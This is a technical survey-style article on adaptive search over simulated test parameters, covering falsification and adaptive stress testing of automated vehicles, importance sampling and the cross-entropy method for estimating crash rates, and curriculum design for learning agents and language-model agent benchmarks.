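# Adaptive search over test parameters: falsification, rare-event sampling and unsupervised environment design

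## Test parameters and the questions asked of them

Adaptive search over test parameters is a way of choosing simulated tests for an automated system. Each test has settings that are fixed before it runs, such as how close a car cuts in or how many passengers a caller wants to book. A program picks the next settings based on how the system did on earlier ones. Engineers who test automated cars use such programs to find crashes and to estimate how rare crashes are. Researchers who train learning agents use them to decide what the agent should practise next. Developers of language-model agents, in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, use them to produce harder tests. The programs have a lot in common, but people use them to answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake a number produced for one question for the answer to another.

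### A cut-in and a flight booking

A cut-in happens when a car changes lane into the space just ahead of another. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) described each cut-in by the bumper-to-bumper gap and the difference in speed between the tested car and the other car as the other car crosses the lane marking. A simulator then computes step by step what happens next and shows whether the tested car brakes in time. The gap ranged up to 90 m in steps of 2 m, and the speed difference ranged from −20 to +10 m/s in steps of 0.4 m/s, with negative values meaning that the gap is closing. This gives a grid of 3,420 possible cut-ins.

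The airline example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a customer-service desk with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the tested agent cannot see. The agent talks to this customer and calls tools that read or change the database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed. The original test had 50 tasks. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) turned the test into a template with eight parameters: one to six actions, one to three passengers, zero to three bags, and five two-way choices (cheapest or earliest flight, direct or not, return or one-way, economy or business, insurance or none). These parameters allow 2,304 combinations. A generator fills in the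 rest of each task at random.

A parameter setting is one full choice of the values that define a test. Driving engineers call it a scenario, reinforcement-learning researchers a level, and builders of agent benchmarks a task. The parameter space is the set of all settings that the simulator or template allows. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines it as a product of ranges, one per parameter, where a range can hold numbers (speed, road friction) or categories (the type of pedestrian). In a benchmark for four-legged robots by Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, a level is a list of eight terrain values between 0 and 1, plus a seed for the random noise. If a setting leaves out the seed, the system's score on that setting is an average over many different tests.

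The choice of parameters affects the results. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, simulated four driver models in 362 cut-ins recorded on German motorways, using both the other car's recorded motion and several simplified versions of it. One simplification, which follows United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, has the car that cuts in hold a constant speed. The simplification changed which runs counted as failures, and the size of the change depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the pass criterion. A space defined by one gap and one speed difference cannot represent a driver who cuts in and then brakes, so no search of that space will find a crash caused by the braking.

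### How often each setting occurs

The deployment distribution is how often each parameter setting occurs in real use. Researchers can measure it for cut-ins. Feng and colleagues extracted 414,770 cut-ins from recordings made by cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Every cell of their grid that accounted for more than a thousandth of the total had a speed difference between −2.4 and +1.2 m/s, so most of the grid seldom occurs in real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) builds its distribution from 11,701 cut-ins in Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic.

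These frequencies depend on the car under test, because other drivers react to it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared cut-ins in front of Waymo's driverless cars with cut-ins in front of human drivers in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymo cars and 9.57 m for the humans, and most of the difference remained when they matched the two groups for speed. Gaps under 10 m were more common in front of the Waymo cars (68.0% against 51.8%), but gaps under 5 m were less common (9.1% against 14.4%). For a driverless car, a distribution measured on human drivers would therefore underestimate the share of gaps under 10 m and overestimate the share under 5 m.

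The problem is worse for the airline desk, where nothing ties the mix of tasks to what callers ask a real airline. Yao and colleagues wrote the 50 tasks by hand, designing each to have exactly one correct outcome, and their headline figure weights every task equally. The customers are simulated by language models, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes are unreliable stand-ins for human users.

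### Four questions and their formulas

θ denotes a parameter setting, Θ the parameter space, D(θ) the deployment distribution, and fail(θ) the chance that the system breaks its specification on θ. The specification is the stated requirement, for example that a car never collides.

**Does any failure exist?** The search for one is falsification:

find θ in Θ such that fail(θ) > 0

D does not appear in this formula. A single crash proves that a failure exists, however odd the circumstances. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence that none exists. If one setting in a million fails, a million random draws will still miss it 37% of the time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also describes a variant that looks for the most likely failure, the failing θ with the highest probability under D. This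 variant uses D but still returns one example, not a failure rate.

**How often does the system fail in use?** This is an expectation over the deployment distribution:

failure rate = Σ D(θ) · fail(θ), summed over all θ in Θ

Typical-case performance is the same sum with the system's score in place of fail(θ). In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this separately from performance on chosen cases. One test puts the car through predefined situations, like a driving exam, and another estimates its crash rate in simulated natural traffic. They cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which is a good reason not to infer the crash rate from extreme cases alone.

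**How bad are the worst cases?** Robustness is performance on the settings that go worst, and its strictest form is a minimum:

worst case = min score(θ), over all θ in Θ

The trouble with a minimum is that one hopeless setting, such as a maze with its goal walled off, drags it to zero for every system. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is more forgiving:

CVaR at α% = average score(θ) over the α% of settings with the lowest scores

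With α = 25, this is the average over the worst quarter of settings. It still depends on how the settings were sampled. The worst quarter of terrains drawn evenly from Θ may not resemble the worst quarter of terrains a robot meets on a building site.

CVaR estimates can also be too low when the same runs are used to pick the worst levels and to score them, as Gilewicz and colleagues illustrate. Suppose a robot succeeds exactly half the time on each of 2,000 levels, and a tester runs four episodes per level. By chance, about a sixteenth of the levels will show no successes and another quarter will show only one. The lowest-scoring quarter of the levels then has an average success rate of 0.19, although the true rate is 0.5. The remedy is to pick the worst levels from one batch of runs and score them on another.

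**Which settings should the system train on next?** An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, coined the term unsupervised environment design (UED) for the automatic choice of training levels from a parameter space. Its simplest form is domain randomization, which draws levels at random regardless of how the agent performs. The draws are typically uniform over Θ rather than from D. In the airline template, uniform draws would give a sixth of all tasks six actions, even if real callers rarely want six things done.

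Adaptive methods instead choose the levels that maximise some measure of usefulness. The two main ones are:

regret(θ) = best return achievable on θ − the agent's return on θ

learnability(θ) = p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on θ

Even the best policy fails on an impossible level, so regret is zero and a regret-maximising program gains nothing by proposing one. A program that minimises the agent's return can succeed by proposing impossible levels. Computing regret requires the best policy for the level, which is unknown in a complex environment, so practical methods use approximations. Learnability, the product p(1 − p), requires only the agent's success rate p and is highest at p = 0.5. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) interprets p as the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement.

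The two measures disagree most about a level that some policy can solve but the agent never does. Such a level has maximal regret and zero learnability. Which measure works better seems to depend on the environment and on what one wants from the agent. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), the proposed algorithm gave by far the best worst-case results with regret on Minigrid, a set of small mazes where the experimenters could compute it. On a harder benchmark, the algorithm beat earlier work only when it used learnability.

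Language-model agents can train this way too. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks by named factors, such as the customer's intent or the pattern of tool use, each with a finite list of values. After each round of training, its system, EvoSyn, shifts effort towards combinations of values that the agent handles badly or that the data cover thinly, again without using D. EvoSyn can also add a factor. An agent that fails refund tasks may really be failing at arithmetic or at doing several operations in the right order, and generating more refund tasks may not help if no factor covers that skill. On two benchmarks of tool-using agents, EvoSyn raised average success 13.3 percentage points above the strongest competing method of generating training tasks.

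### Why grids and random draws run out

A simulator can run all 3,420 cut-ins on the grid, but grids become impractical as parameters are added, because each one multiplies the number of points. Ten values for each of eight terrain parameters make a hundred million levels. Feng and colleagues also studied a car that follows another for 30 seconds while the lead car changes its acceleration every second. Describing this scenario takes 33 numbers, and their grid for it has about 2.5 × 10⁴⁹ points.

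Random draws from D avoid the grid, but rare failures take many runs to measure. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. If failures are rare, the relative error after n runs at failure rate r is about 1/√(nr), so a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% takes roughly 43 failures, or 43 million runs at one failure per million. For their simple cut-in, Feng and colleagues needed 96,300 draws at natural frequencies to reach a precision of 30%, but only 51 when they drew dangerous cut-ins more often and corrected for it with importance weights.

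Uniform draws over Θ avoid the wait for rare events in traffic, but most of them land where there is little to learn. Only 184 of the 3,420 cut-ins were both dangerous enough and common enough for Feng and colleagues' library of critical scenarios, so about 19 in 20 uniform draws would have missed it. Dsouza and colleagues had the same problem with benchmark templates, where many random settings are trivial or unsolvable.

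An adaptive search gets more information from each run by using near misses. A typical cost function for driving is the miss distance, the closest that two cars come to each other. If two cars come within half a metre without crashing, the search can try similar settings next, whereas a pass-or-fail record would show only another pass. This helps a great deal, but searching is still difficult when there are many parameters. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that falsification often scales poorly to the joint movements of many road users and tends to rely on a few hand-picked variables, while rare-event methods commonly assume simplified models of traffic.

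### What the search does to an average

A search that favours failures is efficient, but it draws settings from some other distribution, q, instead of D. Any plain average of the results is therefore an average over q.

Suppose that one cut-in in a thousand is very tight, and that a car crashes in a tenth of those and in no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. A search that spends half its runs on tight cut-ins will produce crashes in 5% of its runs, 500 times the true rate, even if the simulator and every individual result are correct. Multiplying each result by D(θ)/q(θ) would recover the true rate, but that requires knowing both distributions. A falsification program that uses each near miss to choose the next test usually has no q that anyone could write down, and nobody has supplied D for the airline desk.

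The same shift affects scores for language-model agents. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) presents a method for generating harder customer-service tasks, on which agents scored up to 80% worse than on τ²-Bench, the successor to the airline test above. The paper takes this as a sign that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. That may well be right, and the drop is evidence about how agents handle hard tasks. But it doesn't measure how often they would fail real customers, because neither set of tasks includes data on how often real customers make each kind of request.

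Dsouza and colleagues' program takes a target success rate of 25, 50, 75 or 90% and searches for parameter settings at which a given model will achieve it. Across three kinds of task, it missed the target by 5.3 to 13.2 percentage points on average. The same model can therefore score near 25% or near 90% on a single template, depending on the target the designer chose.

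## Adaptive stress testing and the search for crashes in simulated driving

Most falsification programs combine an exact specification, a measure of how far each run was from breaking it, and an optimiser that repeatedly changes the settings to reduce that distance. A successful search produces a failing run that an engineer can replay, but it does not measure typical-case performance or robustness.

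### From a rule to a number

Engineers often write the specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. The survey of black-box testing by Corso and colleagues has an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment:

always not (h < 500 and v < 100)

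This formula converts into a margin, which does the same job as the miss distance does for a plain no-collision rule. At each moment, take the larger of h − 500 and v − 100, since one sufficient separation is enough. Then take the smallest of these values over the whole flight, since the rule must hold throughout:

margin = min over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the margin is 200. At 520 and 60 feet it is 20, and at 450 and 60 feet it is −40, which means the aircraft have broken the rule. The literature calls this number the robustness of the run, which is confusing here because it describes a single run and not performance on the worst settings.

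The minimum and maximum make the margin awkward to optimise. At 700 feet of horizontal separation, reducing vertical separation from 90 to 20 feet leaves the margin at 200, so the optimiser's objective doesn't improve even though the situation becomes more dangerous. Variables with large numerical values also tend to dominate the margin. Smooth approximations and rescaling help with both problems.

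### Choosing an optimiser

A parameter setting can be a few starting values, such as gaps and speeds. It can also be a whole sequence of disturbances, which are changes that the test program makes at every time step, for instance to a pedestrian's acceleration or to a sensor reading. Long sequences are harder to search, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. The main optimisers cope with this in different ways:

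| Optimiser | How it picks the next run | Where it suits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary search | Combines and randomly alters the lowest-margin settings so far | Large spaces that mix numbers and categories; needs only a final score | No guarantee of convergence |
| Surrogate model (Bayesian optimisation) | Fits a cheap statistical model of the margin and tests where it looks promising | Slow simulators and noisy scores | The usual models scale badly to many parameters or many runs |
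| Tree search | Builds the sequence step by step, returning to branches that did well | Long runs on a simulator that can replay a sequence exactly | Continuous disturbances give endless branches |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a policy that picks each disturbance from the current state | Long runs, and simulators with randomness of their own | Needs many runs, and training can fail |

Evolutionary search also works on industrial software. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) applied it to Apollo, the open-source driving system that the Chinese company Baidu uses in its robotaxis. The program altered the obstacles in simulated scenes, guided partly by how well Apollo detected them. The search found weaknesses in Apollo's perception, and some of the resulting scenes ended in collisions.

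### The reward in adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) began as a way to test aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2019) adapted it to cars. AST treats the car's surroundings as the learning agent and the disturbances as its actions. In the paper's experiments, the action at each time step sets six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A run of 100 steps with one pedestrian therefore has 600 adjustable numbers. The actions control all the randomness in the simulation, so the same actions always reproduce the same run.

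The reward has three cases:

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian, which ends the run
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance from car to pedestrian) if the run ends without a collision
- −log(1 + M) at every step before that

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value relative to its usual spread. The expected disturbance is zero, meaning pedestrians keep walking as they were and the sensors read correctly.

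The penalty for a run without a crash is so large that practically any crash earns a higher reward, and the distance term guides the search towards near misses first. Once the search has found crashes, it can increase the reward only by reducing the penalty on the disturbances. If the disturbance penalty at each step were the exact negative log-probability of that step's disturbance, these penalties would add up to the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, and the crash with the highest reward would be the most likely one.

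Plain falsification accepts any failure, even a crash caused by a pedestrian who sprints sideways into traffic. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, explain that this is not enough for driving, because no car can avoid every possible accident. Some failure always exists, and an engineer would rather know about the likely ones.

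However, −log(1 + M) only approximates the log-probability, and the approximation can change which crash scores highest. Under the reward, one large disturbance with M = 10 receives a penalty of 2.4, while ten small ones with M = 1 receive 6.9 in total, so the single large disturbance scores higher. Koren and colleagues model the disturbances with a normal distribution, for which the correct penalty is M²/2. That gives 50 for the large disturbance and 5 for the ten small ones. The search can therefore return a crash that is far less likely under the normal model than one it rejected.

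### A car at a pedestrian crossing

The tested car in these experiments approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour, with no other traffic. It follows a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. With the modification, the car treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle and ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues call this model unsafe, and they wanted to see whether AST would expose its failures.

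The experiments used three set-ups and two optimisers, tree search and reinforcement learning. The first two set-ups had one pedestrian, who started 2 m or 4 m from the centre of the nearer lane. The third kept the 2 m start and added a second pedestrian coming from the other side.

| Set-up | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, reinforcement learning |
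| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Tree search and reinforcement learning both found collisions every time, but those found by reinforcement learning were more likely to occur. Part of the difference in reward comes from small sensor errors that tree search could not reduce to zero. Without those errors, tree search's rewards would have been −71, −15 and −104, still worse than reinforcement learning's.

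The difference in simulator steps is harder to interpret because the tree-search figures are the average for one run multiplied by 100, to allow for the repeats needed for confidence in the result. In the 4 m set-up, a single tree search found a collision with a pedestrian after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than reinforcement learning needed to converge. In the other two set-ups, reinforcement learning needed fewer steps than even a single tree search, by factors of about 6 and 16.

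The 4 m set-up was also the only one to produce a useful bug report. The pedestrian there hardly has to deviate from a normal walk to be hit, which is why the reward is so close to zero. The car is at fault because it ignores the pedestrian until it is almost too late to brake, and Koren and colleagues suggest extending the area it monitors beyond the kerb. In the other two set-ups, they blame the pedestrian and see nothing in the crash that would help a designer.

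### Crashes that the car could not have avoided

Rewarding every collision equally does not steer the search toward crashes that are the car's fault. It is often easier to make a pedestrian walk into the car than to make the car drive into a pedestrian. This problem probably grows as the car improves, because a larger share of the remaining crashes are someone else's fault.

The penalty on unlikely disturbances removes some of these crashes, but many can remain. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) put two cars and two pedestrians at the crossing and used AST to find 25 failures, with half a metre of separation as the threshold. In all 25, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped.

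They then added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. With the same number of search iterations, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. In four others the lead car braked too little, and in six the second car followed it too closely. The bonus therefore uncovered two real faults, but most of the failures were still useless to the car's designers.

Another change to adaptive stress testing (AST) took blame into account by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules. RSS computes a minimum safe distance from speeds, response times and braking ability, and specifies how a car should respond when the distance falls below that minimum, such as by braking at a certain rate. The modified AST counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run.

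Corso and colleagues tested this with one pedestrian, sampling 1,000 disturbance sequences from each trained adversary. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common collisions, such as one where a pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. With the blame rule, the car responded improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for over a quarter of the run. In a typical example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian straight ahead.

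This is a clear improvement, but the rule applies only once the situation is dangerous, so a car that could have slowed down earlier as a precaution may escape blame. The result also depends on chosen constants, here a response time of zero and hard braking at 0.7 g.

The rule can also apply to the other road user. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) counts a crash as valid only if the adversary kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the formula requires 10 m, which is a fixed minimum of 5 m plus 5 m for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the tested car is travelling at 29 m/s behind an adversary at 25 m/s, the requirement rises to about 32 m. The program first trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, with a bonus only for valid crashes. An evolutionary search then replays the adversary's successful manoeuvres from different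 starting lanes, positions and speeds.

On two simple highway controllers, this approach found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone with the same budget. An evolutionary search over fixed manoeuvres, which cannot react to the tested car, beat an earlier learned adversary that could react but was rewarded for any collision. In this test at least, defining failure better seems to have helped more than using a more capable adversary. The roughly 200 distinct failures per controller fell into only about 12 patterns, so the number of failures is a poor guide to the number of faults to fix.

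A third approach puts another driver in the same situation instead of relying on rules. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) replays each generated scenario with an expert driving policy in place of the tested one, and labels the scenario solvable if the expert gets through and unsolvable if it crashes. A solvable label means the crash was avoidable, at least in the simulator, but an unsolvable label is less conclusive because a better driver might still have avoided the crash.

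None of these methods determines how much bad driving by others a car should be able to handle. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue that a car must tolerate some misbehaviour, and that its operational design domain, the conditions it is built to work in, should include the kinds it must tolerate. They know of no method for defining that domain completely, so the boundary between a fault in the car and a situation it was never meant to handle stays vague.

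### A commercial truck

The Intelligent Driver Model is a weak test of AST, so results on it don't show whether AST works on the software that companies deploy. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on a commercial automated truck. A car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the only disturbance is an error in the car's perceived position. The errors follow a normal distribution that widens with distance. At 50 m, its standard deviation along the road is 2 m, which they intend as an upper bound on the error of an acceptable sensor.

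With errors drawn at random from that distribution, the simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in 2,000 runs. A trained AST adversary made the same planner crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. Warner and colleagues also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far. It caused nine crashes in 300 runs and used about 20 times as much computation per crash.

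Those nine crashes were much more likely than the ones AST found, though, with an average log-probability of about −1,491, against −2,870 for AST. So AST fell far short of its purpose here, which is to find the most likely failure. Its adversary had learned to push the perceived car unnecessarily to the right before the leftward error that causes the crash. It had also collapsed onto a narrow set of similar failures.

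Warner and colleagues class four of the nine crashes as unavoidable because stopping in time would have required more than the truck's peak braking of 7 m/s². A driver might still have prevented them by braking earlier. The required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, and if a truck starts braking late, the required braking will pass the limit even when an earlier start would have been enough.

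### Failing shares and clean searches

A crash found by any of these methods proves that the system can fail in the simulator. Whether the real vehicle would fail in the same way depends on the simulator's accuracy, which the truck study did not examine.

The share of runs that fail during a search can change greatly without any change in the vehicle, so it is not a crash rate. When Warner and colleagues tuned AST on the truck, 96% of runs crashed with a learning rate of 0.0003, but only 3% did with a rate of either 0.001 or 0.00005. The truck and the cut-in were the same throughout, so the difference came entirely from how well the adversary had learned.

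In their dynamic-programming study, Corso and colleagues simulated a car turning left at a junction with four other vehicles, which may suddenly speed up, slow down, or signal a turn they don't make. With these disturbances at their assumed natural frequencies, the car crashed in a baseline 0.11% of runs. The crash rate rose to 3.3% when every disturbance was equally likely, and to 22.2%, about 200 times the baseline, with an adversary built to find failures. The baseline is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies, which the researchers chose because they lacked real data. To estimate it from the adversary's runs, a tester would have to reweight them, as in rare-event simulation.

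A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If the assumed errors are right, the truck's 2,000 clean random runs show with 95% confidence that its failure rate in this cut-in is below about 0.15%. An adaptive search without a crash supports no such figure, because its runs are not independent draws from the deployment distribution. The failure may not exist, or the optimiser may have been badly tuned, as it nearly was with the two learning rates that gave 3%. Testers can measure how well their runs cover the parameter space, for example by the size of the largest untested region, but a small region of failures can still lie inside that region.

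### Traffic models learned from recordings

AST needs a model of what other road users are likely to do, and a normal distribution around "keeps walking" is a crude one. Newer generators learn the model from recorded traffic. The early generator STRIVE searched for dangerous behaviour within a learned model of how vehicles move together, but the other vehicles in its scenarios did not react to the tested car. SafeSim later let them react, and produced their paths with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes generators that add objectives for traffic rules and physical realism.

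Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained such a model on nuPlan, a collection of 1,500 hours of human driving. To produce an adversary, they steer one vehicle's path at each denoising step. In its general form, this kind of steering aims for paths x with probability

p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(−βE(x))

where q(x) is the path's probability under the learned model, E(x) is lower for more dangerous paths, and β sets how strongly danger counts. Taking logarithms gives log q(x) − βE(x), which is the same trade-off between likelihood and danger as in AST. The difference is that the likelihood now comes from recorded driving.

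Realistic movement doesn't guarantee that a crash is avoidable. An adversary that only minimises the time to collision tends to aim at the tested car's current position, which leaves the car no time to react. Pal and colleagues therefore aim the adversary at where the car will be slightly later. Their own planner scored better in ordinary traffic than the one they compared it with, but lost more of its score in the generated scenarios. This is a good reason not to infer robustness from scores in ordinary traffic, although a planner that starts with a higher score can also lose more.

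A collision rate alone doesn't show whether a planner could have avoided the crashes, but some comparisons still rate a generator higher for causing more of them. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) reports higher collision rates than a STRIVE-based method for all three planners it tested, and concludes that its scenarios are more adversarial.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses scenarios classed as avoidable and counts as failures only collisions that are the planner's fault and departures from the drivable area. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on these scenarios than on the recorded scenes they came from, and almost all the extra failures were at-fault collisions with the attacking vehicle. The increase depended heavily on the generator.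 A competing method displaced the attacker by a median of 23.7 m, compared with 9.4 m for the paper's own method. One of the planners, Flow Planner, failed on 58% of the competing method's scenarios, compared with 9% of the original scenes.

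## Rare-event simulation of crashes

A program that searches for crashes can also estimate how often they happen, as long as the tester knows how much more often each setting comes up in the search than in real traffic. Rare-event simulation uses this to estimate the failure rate over the deployment distribution D, so it measures typical-case performance, not robustness.

### Why plain sampling takes too long

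Estimating a true failure rate of p from n plain draws from D gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(n·p). For a crash probability of 1 in 100,000, a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes 1/(0.00001 × 0.1²) = 10 million runs, about 100 of which crash. Road testing is even less practical. Zhao, Lam and colleagues calculate in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) that vehicles in the United States covered about 99 million miles per fatal crash in 2013. At that rate, observing 100 fatal crashes would take almost 10 billion miles of driving.

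### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws settings from a different distribution, q, under which crashes are common, and corrects for this with weights. To derive the estimator, multiply and divide each term of the failure rate by q(θ):

p = Σ D(θ) · fail(θ) = Σ q(θ) · [D(θ)/q(θ)] · fail(θ)

The right-hand side is the average of D(θ)/q(θ) × fail(θ) when θ comes from q. A tester can therefore draw n settings from q, record cᵢ = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and compute

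estimate = (1/n) Σ w(θᵢ) · cᵢ, with w(θ) = D(θ)/q(θ)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average over many repetitions, if q(θ) is above zero wherever D(θ) · fail(θ) is. If q gives no probability to some failing settings, the sum omits them and the estimate is too low on average.

In the earlier example, one cut-in in a thousand is very tight and the car crashes in a tenth of those. If half the runs use tight cut-ins, each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs there will be about 500 crashes, whose weights add up to 500 × 0.002 = 1. Dividing by the number of runs gives the correct crash rate of 1 in 10,000. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,900 runs this way, compared with a million with plain sampling.

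If each setting either always fails or never does, the ideal sampler draws only failing settings, in proportion to D. Every weight then equals p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing p, but practical methods can try to approximate it.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approximates the ideal sampler with a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean:

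1. Run a batch of simulations with the current sampler, starting from D or something close to it.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the 1% with the smallest miss distance, whether or not they crashed.
3. Choose the member of the family that maximises Σ w(θᵢ) · log q(θᵢ) over the runs kept. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the new mean is simply the weighted average of their settings.
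4. Repeat until the runs kept are failures of the kind the tester wants to count, then draw a fresh batch for the estimate.

The third step brings the sampler closer to the ideal one for the current danger threshold by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The early rounds use near misses to guide the search, as falsification does. The weights shift the sampler towards dangerous settings that are also fairly likely in traffic.

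The diffusion-based method that Warner and colleagues tried on a commercial truck in 2026 uses a similar loop, with a generative model in place of the simple family of distributions. The generative model can represent more complicated sets of failures, but a weighted estimate also requires the sampler's probability for each draw, which is harder to compute for a diffusion model than for a normal distribution.

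### Six cars on Interstate 80

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to two complete driving systems. The simulation placed the car under test and five others on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. One system relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other steered from rendered camera images and used lidar for the throttle. The method treats both systems as black boxes, so it only needs to observe how they drive.

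To model traffic, O'Kelly and colleagues trained a group of neural networks to imitate the drivers in public recordings of highway traffic. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer, so that each draw gives the surrounding cars a slightly different driving style. They chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves instead of fitting them to data. Starting speeds, for example, ranged from 10 to 20 m/s.

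Importance sampling is fragile with so many parameters because the weight of a run is a product of many ratios. If each of 404 independent parameters contributed a ratio of just 1.02, their product would be about 3,000. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore capped the shift in each network weight's mean at 0.01, which also kept the simulated drivers reasonably human-like. Within this limit, the tuned sampler boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it drive 20% faster.

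The danger measure is the smallest time to collision during a run, where time to collision is how long two cars would take to meet if both kept their speed and heading. O'Kelly and colleagues measured it from the centre of the tested car, so it stays above zero even in a crash. They estimated how often it fell below thresholds between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. These probabilities only approximate crash rates. Their example videos include a crash with a minimum of 0.56 seconds and a run without a crash at 0.23. Sideswipes also give smaller values than front or rear collisions, so they are more likely to fall below a threshold.

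For the lidar system, they estimated these frequencies per million runs, with standard errors:

| Method and number of runs | Below 0.14 s | Below 0.15 s | Below 0.19 s | Below 0.20 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling, 1.3 million | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 81 ± 8 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain sampling, 100,000 | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |

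O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, based on how many more dangerous runs the tuned sampler produces. But more dangerous runs don't always give a better estimate. With 100,000 runs per method, cross-entropy sampling cut the standard error by more than a third at a threshold of 0.14 seconds and by about half at 0.15 seconds. It did not reduce the error at 0.20 seconds, where the event is common enough for plain sampling to work.

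The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used for tuning (100 rounds of 5,000). At the 0.14-second threshold, the 100,000 weighted runs were equivalent to about 250,000 plain ones, half the number used for tuning. Tuning can take far fewer runs. For the camera system, O'Kelly and colleagues used 20 rounds of 1,000 runs and saw similar behaviour with as few as 100 runs per round. The estimated rate below 0.22 seconds was then 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113 ± 46 from the same number of plain runs.

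### What the larger speed-ups count

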